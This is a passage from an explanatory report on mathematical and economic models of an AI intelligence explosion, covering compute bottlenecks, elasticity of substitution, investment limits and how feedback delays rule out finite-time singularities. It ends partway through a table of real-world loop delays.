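Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort directly, from one company's inputs. Each year after late 2022, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. The equations use continuous growth rates, which are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1 per year, respectively.

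If staff are the only input, r is 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3, and the loop explodes. But researchers also need computers to test their ideas. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, and after some adjustments Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing makes up about two-thirds of research costs. Weighting the growth rates by these shares gives growth in research effort of 1.15, which lowers r to 0.96.

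That is still too high for a loop in which the computers are fixed. When S doubles, the number of researchers doubles but the computing available for experiments does not, so total effort rises by only 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). Under this assumption, the number to compare with 1 is a third of r, which is about 0.3 for OpenAI. Ho and Whitfill make the same adjustment to their estimates from paper counts, which brings all the central values below 1, to between 0.4 and 0.6.

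The same growth rates therefore give 1.3, 0.96 or 0.3, depending on how computers enter the equation. This choice affects the result more than most of the errors in the data do.

### Substitutes and complements

Taking a third of r assumes a particular relationship between researchers and computers. Economists call two inputs complements when more of one is of little use without more of the other, and substitutes when one can easily replace the other. In a bakery, bakers and ovens are complements, because extra bakers soon have to wait for an oven. Two brands of flour are substitutes.

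The standard measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, a company that wants to minimise its costs raises its ratio of computing to researchers by σ%. Inputs with σ above 1 count as substitutes, and those with σ below 1 as complements. A common formula for the combined effort F, with equal weight on computing K and labour L, is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

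The table applies this formula to a company whose computing stays at 1 while its labour rises from 1, on the assumption that research speed is proportional to F.

| Labour | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 4.6 times as fast | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 100 times | 35 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 330 | 32 | 10 | 1 |
| Unlimited | no limit | no limit | 32 | 1 |

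When σ is below 1, there is a limit to how much extra labour can speed up research. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a ρ of −0.2, which corresponds to the column for σ = 0.83. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Such a limit rules out a singularity but still allows a large acceleration.

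Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when the software loop explodes. In the notation used here, their conditions are:

- if σ is above 1, λ must be greater than β, as in the model without experiments;
- if σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's share of research must be greater than β;
- if σ is below 1, β must be negative, so that each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

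They consider a negative β implausible, since human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI. So in their model, whether an explosion is a realistic possibility depends on σ.

To estimate σ, they examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their costs rose. This is expected of companies that minimize costs when the two inputs are substitutes. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58.

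The result reverses if research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest current models. Such experiments have become more expensive relative to researchers' pay, because the models have grown faster than the price of computing has fallen. Companies kept paying for them anyway, which suggests that researchers can't do without them. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra labour is worthless without extra experiments.

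Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The data for the first are somewhat better, but if it described research correctly, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed σ, and it changed σ enormously.

Whitfill and Wu's data are weakest for the second version, which needs figures for research computing by company and year. They had none, so they took one news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the data provide very little evidence about what happens when it does. The second estimate could be badly wrong, as they warn. The headcounts also mix researchers with sales and office staff, and the model treats all labour as equally good.

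### Ways round the bottleneck

One reply is that better software also makes experiments more efficient. Eth and Davidson observe that past algorithmic improvements have done this for both experiments and training runs. If doubling S also doubles the number of experiments that the fixed computers can run, both inputs double, so combined effort doubles whatever the value of σ. The condition for an explosion is then λ greater than β again.

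The loop works if researchers can keep testing ideas on models of the same ability, which take less computing to train as software improves. If they must test ideas at the frontier, a company that uses its more efficient software to train the most capable model its computers allow still needs as much computing as before for each run, so it can't do more of them. Efficiency reduces the computing needed for research and for training at a given level of ability by the same proportion, so the gain cancels.

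Researchers could also learn more from small experiments. If a test using a thousandth of the computing power predicts the full-size result, the same computers can run a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. An advantage that kept growing as AI researchers got better at designing and interpreting experiments could change them. Chan and colleagues note that people can already extrapolate some results from very small models. They expect more research to improve this, though small tests may miss whatever works only at large scale.

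Another argument is that companies in the data could hire more people, but not people who think 30 times as fast or who are much better than anyone alive at choosing which experiment to run. Past hiring therefore can't show how well such researchers would manage with limited computing.

Some evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on access to the company's internal information. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

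Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that progress sped up although the growth of training computing did not. He takes this as evidence against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps unless computing also grows faster. The speed-up doesn't test the moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that fixed computing would cap progress at several times today's pace. The σ = 0.83 column in the table, for example, is compatible with a doubling. The speed-up also doesn't show what would happen if training runs stopped growing and researchers could no longer find the improvements that appear only at larger scales.

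He raises his estimate of how much research labour each gain in capability yields, but changes his view of the bottleneck only slightly. Outsiders can't examine the reasoning closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

Ho and Whitfill would prefer experiments to further analysis of company accounts. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and counting the useful innovations each group produces. They also suggest testing how often ideas that work in small training runs work in large ones. The second test is difficult because checking an idea at the frontier requires a training run that very few organisations can afford.

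### How fast and how far

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), another Forethought report, Davidson and Houlden built a simulation that includes these uncertainties. It begins on the day a company deploys AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which raises cognitive labour 900-fold. In the simulation, the stock of computers stays fixed and people never pause the work to check that it is safe.

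They combine labour and computing with σ equal to 1, so that a shortage of experiments slows research but never stops it. The number of researchers is proportional to S, as in the basic model. The simulation then advances one doubling of S at a time, and the length of each doubling is that of the one before multiplied by

2^(p(1/r − 1)).

The term p is λ reduced to account for the fixed stock of computers, and r is p divided by β. When r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last. If p is 1.40, β is 1.01 and λ is not reduced for computing, the formula gives the same 76% as before.

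Davidson and Houlden also build in a ceiling. Each doubling lowers r by the same amount, chosen so that r reaches zero when software is as good as it can ever get. They then ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges:

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| r at the start, after allowing for fixed computers | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
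| Room for improvement in efficiency | a factor of 10^6 to 10^16 | about 10^10 |

Davidson and Houlden's median r is two or three times as high as the values Ho and Whitfill get after lowering their estimates to account for limited computing power. Davidson and Houlden make a similar allowance, but they also adjust for AI systems becoming smarter as well as more numerous.

Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of the immediate speed-up mostly on opinion. Five AI researchers, asked how much such a workforce would accelerate AI progress overall, gave answers between 2 and 20 times, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of all progress, so with fixed hardware, a fivefold overall speed-up means software progress ten times as fast. When the same researchers estimated each source of acceleration separately, such as fewer bugs and more small-scale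 experiments, the average rose to 14 times overall, or 28 times for software. In another survey, researchers expected their progress to be 40% slower with a tenth of the computing power, which implies a speed-up of 21 times by a longer chain of assumptions. The median of 8 is lower than the converted figures of 10, 28 and 21.

The results measure progress in years at the recent pace, from hardware and software combined:

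| Amount of progress | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years of progress in one would be roughly the step from GPT-2, which produced mostly rambling text, to the first ChatGPT, but starting from systems that already match the best human researchers. Davidson and Houlden have little faith in the exact percentages, but they take seriously the conclusion that progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as now and might be ten times as fast. They conclude that it would not be 30 times as fast without a completely new approach to AI, because a year of recent progress corresponds to about a tenfold gain in effective computing. Thirty years' worth would therefore need a gain of 10^30, and their most generous ceiling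 is 10^16.

The feedback contributes less to these results than one might expect. Because r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software efficiency, it drops below 1 after a fraction 1 − 1/r of the doublings between the starting level and the ceiling, where r is the starting value. For the median r of 1.2, this fraction is one-sixth. With room for a 10^10-fold improvement, or about 33 doublings, progress accelerates for the first five or six and then slows down. Much of the predicted progress in such a run comes from the sudden arrival of the new workforce. Progress accelerates for more than half of the doublings only if r starts above 2.

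Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this rule for the decline of r is a guess, and the actual decline could be slower or faster. Their results hold up in one variant where companies retrain their models from scratch and another where automation arrives gradually. In all these runs the company adds no computers after the start, which they call an obviously conservative assumption.

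## Investment: constant spending, growing spending and economic bottlenecks

Real companies add computers, and in Solomonoff's model all the growth comes from buying them. Annual spending is constant, but the research community still becomes infinite because each year's machines add to those bought earlier, and the same money buys more of them every year.

The equations can also handle a budget that grows at a steady rate g, so that yearly spending R becomes R e^(gt). The number of machines it buys is then proportional to z = x e^(gt), which grows at the rate kc + g. This equals k(c + g/k), so the equations are the same as before with c replaced by c + g/k. A growing budget therefore has the same effect on the date as g/k extra human communities working from the start. If spending doubles every four years, g equals k, which amounts to one extra community. The table gives the results for R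 = 0.1.

| Yearly budget | Years to infinity |
|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 5.2 |
| Doubles every four years | 8.4 |
| Constant | 11.0 |
| Halves every four years | 16.9 |
| Halves every two years | 81 |
| Halves every year | never |

The model can therefore reach infinity even if the budget shrinks. If the budget halves every four years, human researchers alone lower prices fast enough to make up for the cuts. If it halves every two years, total spending in Solomonoff's example is less than $29 million. The model still reaches infinity, but only after the community has been stuck at about twice its original size for a long time. This second result is implausible because it requires machines to work for decades without wearing out. If just 2% of them failed each year, the model would not reach infinity with this budget.

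### Wear

Let δ be the fraction of machines that wear out each year. Humans make up 1 of the community and machines the remaining c − 1, so the spending equation becomes

dc/dt = R x − δ(c − 1).

With a constant budget of R = 0.1, the infinity point moves from 11.0 years to 12.3 years if machines wear out at a rate of 20% a year, which gives them an average life of five years. At 50% a year, it moves to 14.1 years.

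Wear can't prevent the blow-up here. Human researchers keep lowering the price of computing even if there are no machines, so the budget eventually buys more machines than wear out. After that, wear matters less and less. At a time τ before the blow-up, the community is close to 2/(kτ), so wear removes about 2δ/(kτ) a year, while the budget adds about 2/(kτ²). The ratio of wear to additions is δτ, which goes to zero as the blow-up approaches. When the community is a hundred times its original size, annual wear of 20% removes about 20 human communities' worth of machines a year, and the budget adds about 900.

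Nor does wear move the threshold for diminishing returns. λ still has to exceed β, because wear only makes the stock of machines newer.

### Who pays for the factories?

A bigger omission is the cost of manufacturing. In Solomonoff's progress equation, researchers alone make computing cheaper. In practice, a new generation of chips also needs new factories and equipment, and a single leading-edge factory costs roughly $20 billion.

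Suppose the industry has to spend a fixed sum P on new plant for each doubling of x, and can spend F a year. It can then achieve at most F/P doublings a year, however many researchers it has. If F is constant, x grows exponentially at best and cannot reach infinity in finite time. The real constraint could be tighter, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years according to Rock's law, an old industry rule of thumb. If P doubled every time x did, each doubling of x would take twice as long as the last, and x would grow only linearly.

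Even with a constant P, total spending is large. In Solomonoff's main example, x rises 8,700-fold, or about 13 doublings, before the community reaches a hundred times its original size. At $20 billion per doubling, the plant would cost $260 billion, whereas he allows $109 million for machines. By the end, x doubles every two weeks, so spending on plant would reach about $500 billion a year.

Solomonoff could ignore this because a buyer spending $10 million a year is a tiny customer of the chip industry, and other customers pay for most of the factories. But his constant budget then depends on growing spending elsewhere in the economy, which might not continue.

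### The return on the worst investment

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Robin Hanson (1998) asks what investors would need for the whole economy to grow as fast as computing power. He notes that computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century, while consumption per person had doubled about every 35 years.

He counts as capital anything that helps to make things people want, including skills and knowledge. His model, with the values he uses for preferences and for the investor's share, comes down to three relations:

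- the return investors require = 3% + the growth rate of consumption per person;
- the return investors receive = half of a project's total return, since other people capture the rest, for example by copying an invention;
- the growth rate of the economy = the share of capital used to make more capital × the total return.

The first relation holds because people who expect to be much richer next year need a good reason to give anything up this year. The last row of the table, calculated for this report, applies the same relations to an economy that doubles every two years. The other rows are Hanson's estimates.

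| | Growth per person | Population growth | Return to investors | Total return | Share of capital reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6% | 7% |
| 1825 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 3.8% | 8% | 17% |
| 1905 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 9% | 25% |
| 1995 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 10% | 34% |
| Doubling every two years | 33% | 1.4% | 36% | 73% | 48% |

The total return would have to rise from 10% a year to 73%. This is the return on the worst project that anyone still funds. Excellent projects do little to raise it, because investors race to be first. Hanson's example is Microsoft, whose dominance of PC operating systems gave it very attractive investments. Its rivals had foreseen the value of this dominance and spent heavily to win it, so competition used up much of the exceptional return. If people anticipate a technology that makes a moderate number of projects far more profitable,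 it may have no effect on growth.

To raise the return on the worst project, a technology must improve nearly every kind of capital. Production needs land, energy, specialised workers, distribution, regulatory approval and much else, and the slowest of these to improve becomes a bottleneck. Hanson notes that even free electricity generation would make little difference in the short term, because most of what consumers pay covers delivery. He doubts that any single technology could improve nearly all capital quickly. All new technologies together might, and he gets a date of around 2150 by extending the trend in saving.

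Commenting on the essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that the trend rests on three data points, not counting a very crude one for 1750, and that people might have saved more simply because saving had become safer. Hanson agreed that the extrapolation was problematic and said he had offered it mainly to show where the economy had been within his model. Bostrom also suggested that superintelligence together with nanotechnology would be broad enough to meet the condition. Hanson accepted that both could have very wide uses, but was more sceptical that early breakthroughs would quickly lead to more advanced ones.

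Machines that can do all human work, including building more machines, are the clearest case that would satisfy Hanson. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) shows that such an economy grows exponentially even if the machines never improve, because each can build others. If they improve at a steady rate, growth becomes super-exponential.

People could in principle stop this by consuming the proceeds instead of reinvesting them, but Trammell and Korinek calculate that they would not cut saving fast enough. The return on investment rises with the productivity of the machines, so an invested dollar grows as a double exponential. As long as people's willingness to trade consumption now for consumption later stays roughly the same, their planned consumption has to grow as a double exponential too. People would save little enough to slow growth only if they lost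 interest in extra future consumption quickly enough as they got richer.

A double exponential is finite at every date. A finite-time singularity also requires the growing output to speed up the research that improves the machines.

### Output that finances research

Davidson and colleagues combine the technological and economic feedback loops in a network of research sectors. In the technological loop, progress in each sector makes research in others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

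A simplified version, worked out for this reference, shows what goes into such a condition. The amount of AI work, E, is the product of software efficiency, hardware efficiency and the money invested in computers. Let f be the share of the work in some activity that AI does, and suppose that a 1% increase in E raises the total effort there by f%. Software research has a return r_S, hardware research r_H, and research on general productivity r_G. The number of human workers is constant. Growth explodes if

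r_S f_S + r_H f_H + 1.5 r_G f_G + f_Y > 1.

Each term is the extra AI work that comes back from a 1% increase in E:

- r_S f_S comes through better software. Research effort rises by f_S%, and software eventually improves by r_S times as much.
- r_H f_H comes through better chips in the same way.
- 1.5 r_G f_G comes through general productivity, which raises output and so the money available for computers. The factor of 1.5 is there because a more productive economy also accumulates more buildings and ordinary machinery.
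- f_Y comes through AI doing part of the work of producing goods, which also raises output.

If the total is above 1%, each increase in AI work leads to a larger one. Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β give an r_H of 5 for chips and an r_G of about 0.29 for the whole economy. Estimates of r_S fall on both sides of 1, so r_S is set to 1 here. If the same share f of every listed activity is automated, the thresholds are as follows.

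| What AI partly automates | Left side of the condition | Threshold from the simplified condition | Threshold in Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware research alone | 5f | 20% | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | 16.7% | 17% |
| Everything | 7.44f | 13.4% | 13% |

The close match suggests that these few numbers account for most of the result. Hardware matters most because its r is so high, and automating the rest of the economy lowers the threshold by only a few percentage points. If Bloom's narrower count of research effort at Intel were right, r_H would be about 2.6, and the threshold for hardware alone would be 39%.

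The three thresholds seem surprisingly low. Crossing one means only that growth keeps accelerating if nothing else changes. Growth can still be slow, and just above the threshold the singularity may be centuries away. This could explain why there has been no explosive growth, even though AI may already do more than 13% of the work in some kinds of research.

Davidson and colleagues estimated how soon a singularity would occur using a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the singularity comes within six years. Under the simplified condition, a singularity requires contributions that total more than 1. Software contributes exactly 1, hardware 0.25 and the rest of the economy 0.07, for a total of 1.32. The singularity therefore depends on the small amount of automation outside software.

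A rough calculation gives a similar date. Suppose software efficiency starts by tripling every year and hardware starts by improving 35% a year, with the same returns as before, λ = 1 and a fixed number of computers. The feedback from better software exactly offsets the growing difficulty of improving it, so software progress speeds up only as hardware improves. Both reach infinity after 7.2 years. Buying more computers would bring the date forward. But after 5.6 years software has already improved ten-billion-fold, which was the median limit in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, so the model probably doesn't apply to the last year and a half.

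The result also depends on how much software research relies on computing for experiments. If computing makes up two-thirds of the input, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, 5% automation elsewhere no longer meets the simplified condition, though a little over 6% would.

### What stays scarce

In all these calculations, a 1% increase in AI work always raises research effort by the same percentage, however much AI there already is. This means the elasticity of substitution between the tasks AI does and those people do is 1, so enough AI can make up for any shortage of people. Many economists think the true elasticity is lower. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may be limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve. They build on William Baumol's "cost disease". As productivity rose rapidly in farming and manufacturing,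 their share of the economy shrank, and growth came to depend more on services whose productivity rises slowly.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies this to research. He assumes that progress depends on the harmonic mean of the output of many tasks, which corresponds to an elasticity of one half. A harmonic mean depends mostly on its smallest values. If two equally important tasks both start at 1 and one becomes infinitely productive, the mean rises only to 2.

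Machines and other non-labour inputs account for about a third of research spending. If they became infinitely productive at everything they now do, research on a given budget would go 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of those inputs, and not the telescopes, centrifuges and buildings, research would go 1.44 times as fast. AI would speed up research much more by taking over people's tasks.

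| Share of people's research tasks that machines take over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Jones concludes that, however clever AI is, a tenfold speed-up requires it to take over about half of the tasks people now do in research. He thinks superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but would speed up drug development less because so much of it is experiment. Faster progress in a few fields might still do little for the economy, which has bottlenecks of its own, a problem he calls a "double bottleneck".

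His evidence for the harmonic mean comes from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which the typical estimate was close to that mean. That study compared teams of different people, not different machines. He also argues that a computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

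The economy-wide version can produce even smaller gains. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. If a group of tasks with a share s of total costs becomes infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so with σ = 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Even if AI did half of all paid work (a third of the economy) with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than 20%. This result depends heavily on σ. With σ = 0.75, output would more than triple in the same scenario.

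These are one-off gains from automating a fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti also simulate the feedback in which output funds research and research automates more tasks. If automation continues as it has in American business generally, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its previous trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Income can become infinite only if every task is automated, or if the share left to people shrinks towards zero. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which is 0.5% a year in the model.

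Bottlenecks delay the singularity in the fast case but don't prevent it. A single equation with the same feedback and the same initial growth would reach infinity in about 23 years, while the full model takes about 40.

The slow case depends on uncertain estimates. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number that works like the sum in the condition above, with an explosion if it exceeds 1. For the business calibration they get 0.95, assuming that capital's share of income settles at about 36%. But the parameters in their preliminary draft imply a share of 41%, which would raise the number to 1.13. The calibration's historical data are also uncertain, because they asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks industry had automated and when. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines in business as a whole may have improved barely faster than people,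 rather than 3.6 percentage points a year faster.

A fixed resource can also hold growth back. In Trammell and Korinek's model, land receives 5% of income and its supply is fixed. Steady technological progress then can't make output grow super-exponentially, so output doesn't become infinite in finite time. But full automation still makes output grow 20 times as fast as productivity, compared with about 1.5 times today, so productivity growth of 1% a year would mean output growth of 20%.

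### Automating faster than bottlenecks bind

Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if machines take over tasks fast enough. Benjamin Jones's harmonic mean shows why. Suppose machines are so productive that only people's tasks limit research. When machines take over half of those tasks, half as many slow steps remain and twice as many people can work on each, so the limit on research speed becomes four times as high.

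The share of tasks left to people has to keep falling as AI grows. For hardware research, with an r of 5, AI would have to take over about 7% of the tasks people still do each time AI work doubles. Research effort would then rise by 15% with each doubling, the same as with 20% automation and no bottlenecks. For software research, with an r of 1, AI would have to take over almost 30% of the remaining tasks with each doubling.

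The seven per cent rate has to continue down to the last few tasks, which are presumably the hardest to automate. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert, and concludes that growth won't accelerate until AI has automated the vast majority of such weak links. New tools can also create new tasks for people. Bronwyn Hall, discussing Benjamin Jones's paper, observed that computers transformed important parts of particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the research tasks.

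The pace of past automation may be a poor guide to its future pace. The blogger Bayesian Investor agreed with much of a talk by Charles Jones, but expects the economy to grow by at least 30% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) compares this with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, and attributes the gap to automation arriving earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Both forecasts assume that output depends on its scarcest inputs. They differ mainly over when AI can supply those inputs, and the growth equations take that timing as given.

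### Borrowing for computers

Spending on AI has grown rather than stayed constant. OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022, and at that rate a budget of $1 billion would reach almost $700 billion in five years. No company can keep this up for long unless revenue from AI pays for it. Spending that started at 1% of world output and doubled every year would exceed world output within about seven years if output kept growing at its usual pace.

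For now, AI companies are borrowing some of the money they invest. In July 2026 the Bank of England listed a possible stock market bubble and AI companies' increasingly complex and opaque debt among the threats to the financial system, according to Radio Royal's *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence, Bank of England says*. The Bank also questioned how large the productivity gains would be, when they would come, and whether the companies could make money from AI. It still thought AI could raise productivity in a range of sectors and support long-term growth.

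Hanson's point about races suggests that AI companies' profits could disappoint even if the technology does everything its makers hope. If several companies spend heavily to be first, the spending can use up most of the gain and customers can get much of the rest through lower prices, leaving little profit to repay lenders.

If a halt in lending merely stopped AI companies from raising their budgets, spending would be constant, as in Solomonoff's model, which delays the infinity point without removing it. If it also reduced orders enough to stop chip makers from building new factories, the price of computing would stop falling. The community would then grow only linearly on a constant budget, and would eventually stop growing as hardware wore out.

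## Delays: why each turn of the loop must take less and less time

Even a chip maker with unlimited money needs years to build a factory. The growth equations so far omit such delays. In Solomonoff's model, a fall in the price of computing immediately adds machines to the research community, and they start lowering the price further without delay. In the software model, an improvement in S immediately makes every artificial researcher more productive.

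Real feedback happens in steps. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cover that distance, so the volume rises in steps at that interval. A smooth curve describes steps this short well enough. But an AI company that has to train a new model before it benefits from a discovery may wait for months, and Ord argues that this delay changes which kinds of growth are possible.

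He calls the time for one turn of the loop the "generation time". The term comes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, where it means the average time from a birth, infection or fission to the ones it causes.

### Growth in rounds

Under the law dy/dt = y², starting from y = 1, y reaches infinity after one unit of time. If y² is instead added only at the end of each unit of time, y grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million over the first five units. This growth is double-exponential, but y never reaches infinity in finite time.

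If each round of the loop takes a fixed time, even a steeper growth law doesn't produce a finite-time singularity. By any given date the loop has completed a finite number of rounds, and each round adds a finite amount. If each round adds e^y instead of y², y grows as a tower of exponentials that gets one level taller every round, but it is still finite at every date. The same is true if the rounds vary in length but never get shorter than some minimum.

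A shrinking doubling time is a sign of super-exponential growth, but not necessarily of a coming singularity. In the y² example, y doubles more than five times during the fourth round and almost eleven times during the fifth, so its doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays the same.

### Ord's two conditions

A singularity requires infinitely many rounds before a fixed date. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds, and let G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on be the gains they produce. Ord proves that the quantity reaches infinity in finite time if and only if

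T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + … is infinite.

He calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the ancient paradoxes about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time, and the second the boundlessness condition. Both are necessary for a finite-time singularity. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and if the gains add up to a finite number, the quantity stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. Together the conditions are sufficient, because infinitely many rounds then finish by a fixed date and carry the quantity past every finite level.

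Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other, as Ord shows with two extreme loops. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies the quantity A by 2^A. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no upper limit, so this loop has no singularity. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The slightly larger exponent is enough to make the total time finite, at about 100.6 years. The gains still add up to infinity, so A becomes infinite at that date.

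Long before then, though, the loop without a singularity is far ahead. Starting from A = 1, the first loop passes 10^619 in 25 months, while the second has gained only about 69 after fifty years and about 460 by the last year before its singularity. Ord's theorem identifies which models reach infinity, but whether a model does so can be almost unrelated to how fast it grows at any date that matters.

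Machines that design their successors meet the Zeno condition only if their speed grows fast enough from one generation to the next. The rounds take a finite total time if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but an infinite time if it is only n times as fast. Ord credits Moravec with finding this threshold, which has the same form as the integral test for continuous equations.

### A floor of three months

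The doublings in Yudkowsky's speed explosion take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years. If no doubling could take less than three months, perhaps because the designers have to wait for a training run, the first four would be unaffected, since the fourth takes exactly three months. Speed would then be 16 times its starting value, and it would keep doubling every three months, a 16-fold rise each year.

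| Shortest possible round | Yearly growth once rounds stop shrinking | Years to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2-fold | 21 |
| Six months | 4-fold | 12 |
| Three months | 16-fold | 7.8 |
| One month | about 4,000-fold | 5.1 |
| One week | more than 10^15-fold | 4.2 |
| No minimum | no finite value | 4.0 |

Any minimum removes the singularity, but a one-week minimum delays the millionfold rise by less than three months.

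The table is based on the assumption that each round doubles the speed. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear. If each round multiplied the speed by a larger factor than the last, as in the y² example, growth would remain super-exponential despite the floor on the length of a round.

### Adding a delay to the equations

A delay can also go straight into a differential equation. Li and colleagues do this for the software model. They suppose that an improvement takes a time D to deploy, so the artificial researchers run on the software of D ago, while the difficulty of the next improvement depends on today's software:

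dS/dt = a S(t)^(1−β) × [C S(t − D)]^λ.

They prove that if D is positive and constant, S stays finite at every date, whatever the value of r. For a period of length D after the start, the workforce depends only on software that existed at the start. A workforce whose size is settled in advance can't produce infinite progress when improvements keep getting harder. The same argument applies to each later period of length D.

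If r is above 1, double-exponential growth remains. In the long run, the logarithm of S is multiplied by r in every period D. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.386, the ratio that Chan and colleagues use, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Each doubling squares S, for example from 100 to 10,000 and then to 100 million.

Growth takes time to reach this pace. If software initially grows at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months, the model without a delay reaches infinity after 16.65 months. With a three-month delay and software that was constant before the start, S has grown only about tenfold by then, about 50-fold after two years and roughly 5,000-fold after three.

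The theorem doesn't cover systems in which part of the benefit returns immediately. Such a system can still blow up if the immediate part alone is strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. With Chan and colleagues' exponents, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, more than 72% of λ would have to come from the immediate part. If the whole benefit is delayed by even an hour, the theorem still rules out a singularity, although such a short delay makes almost no difference to forecasts until growth is very fast.

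Solomonoff's own model is even less sensitive to a delay because it has no diminishing returns. Suppose buyers pay the price on the day they order, each machine starts work a year later, and orders began a year before the clock starts. With R = 0.1, the community grows as follows.

| Years since start | Community with no delay | Community with a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 4.9 |
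| 11 | no finite value | 7.2 |
| 12 | – | 13 |
| 13 | – | 35 |

With the delay, the community reaches a hundred times its original size after about 13.6 years instead of 10.9, and it passes a million times its original size before the end of year 15. The delay therefore postpones Solomonoff's Milestone G by less than three years, although it removes the infinity point.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a speed limit from the delay. He measures progress on a logarithmic scale and divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder. The resulting ratio, R_AI, is roughly how much further progress a small extra improvement causes after one pass through the loop. If R_AI is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. However fast research is otherwise, the rate of this growth can't exceed ln(R_AI)/D,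 where D is the delay. With an R_AI of 2 and a delay of half a year, a small improvement can at most double every six months. Faster research brings growth closer to this limit, but only a shorter delay or stronger feedback can raise it.

### How long real loops take

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate the delays in AI software, chip technology and chip production. Ord adds one shorter and one longer example, so the delays range from seconds to decades.

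| Step | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Redesigning the scaffold, the program that runs a finished model as an agent | Seconds |
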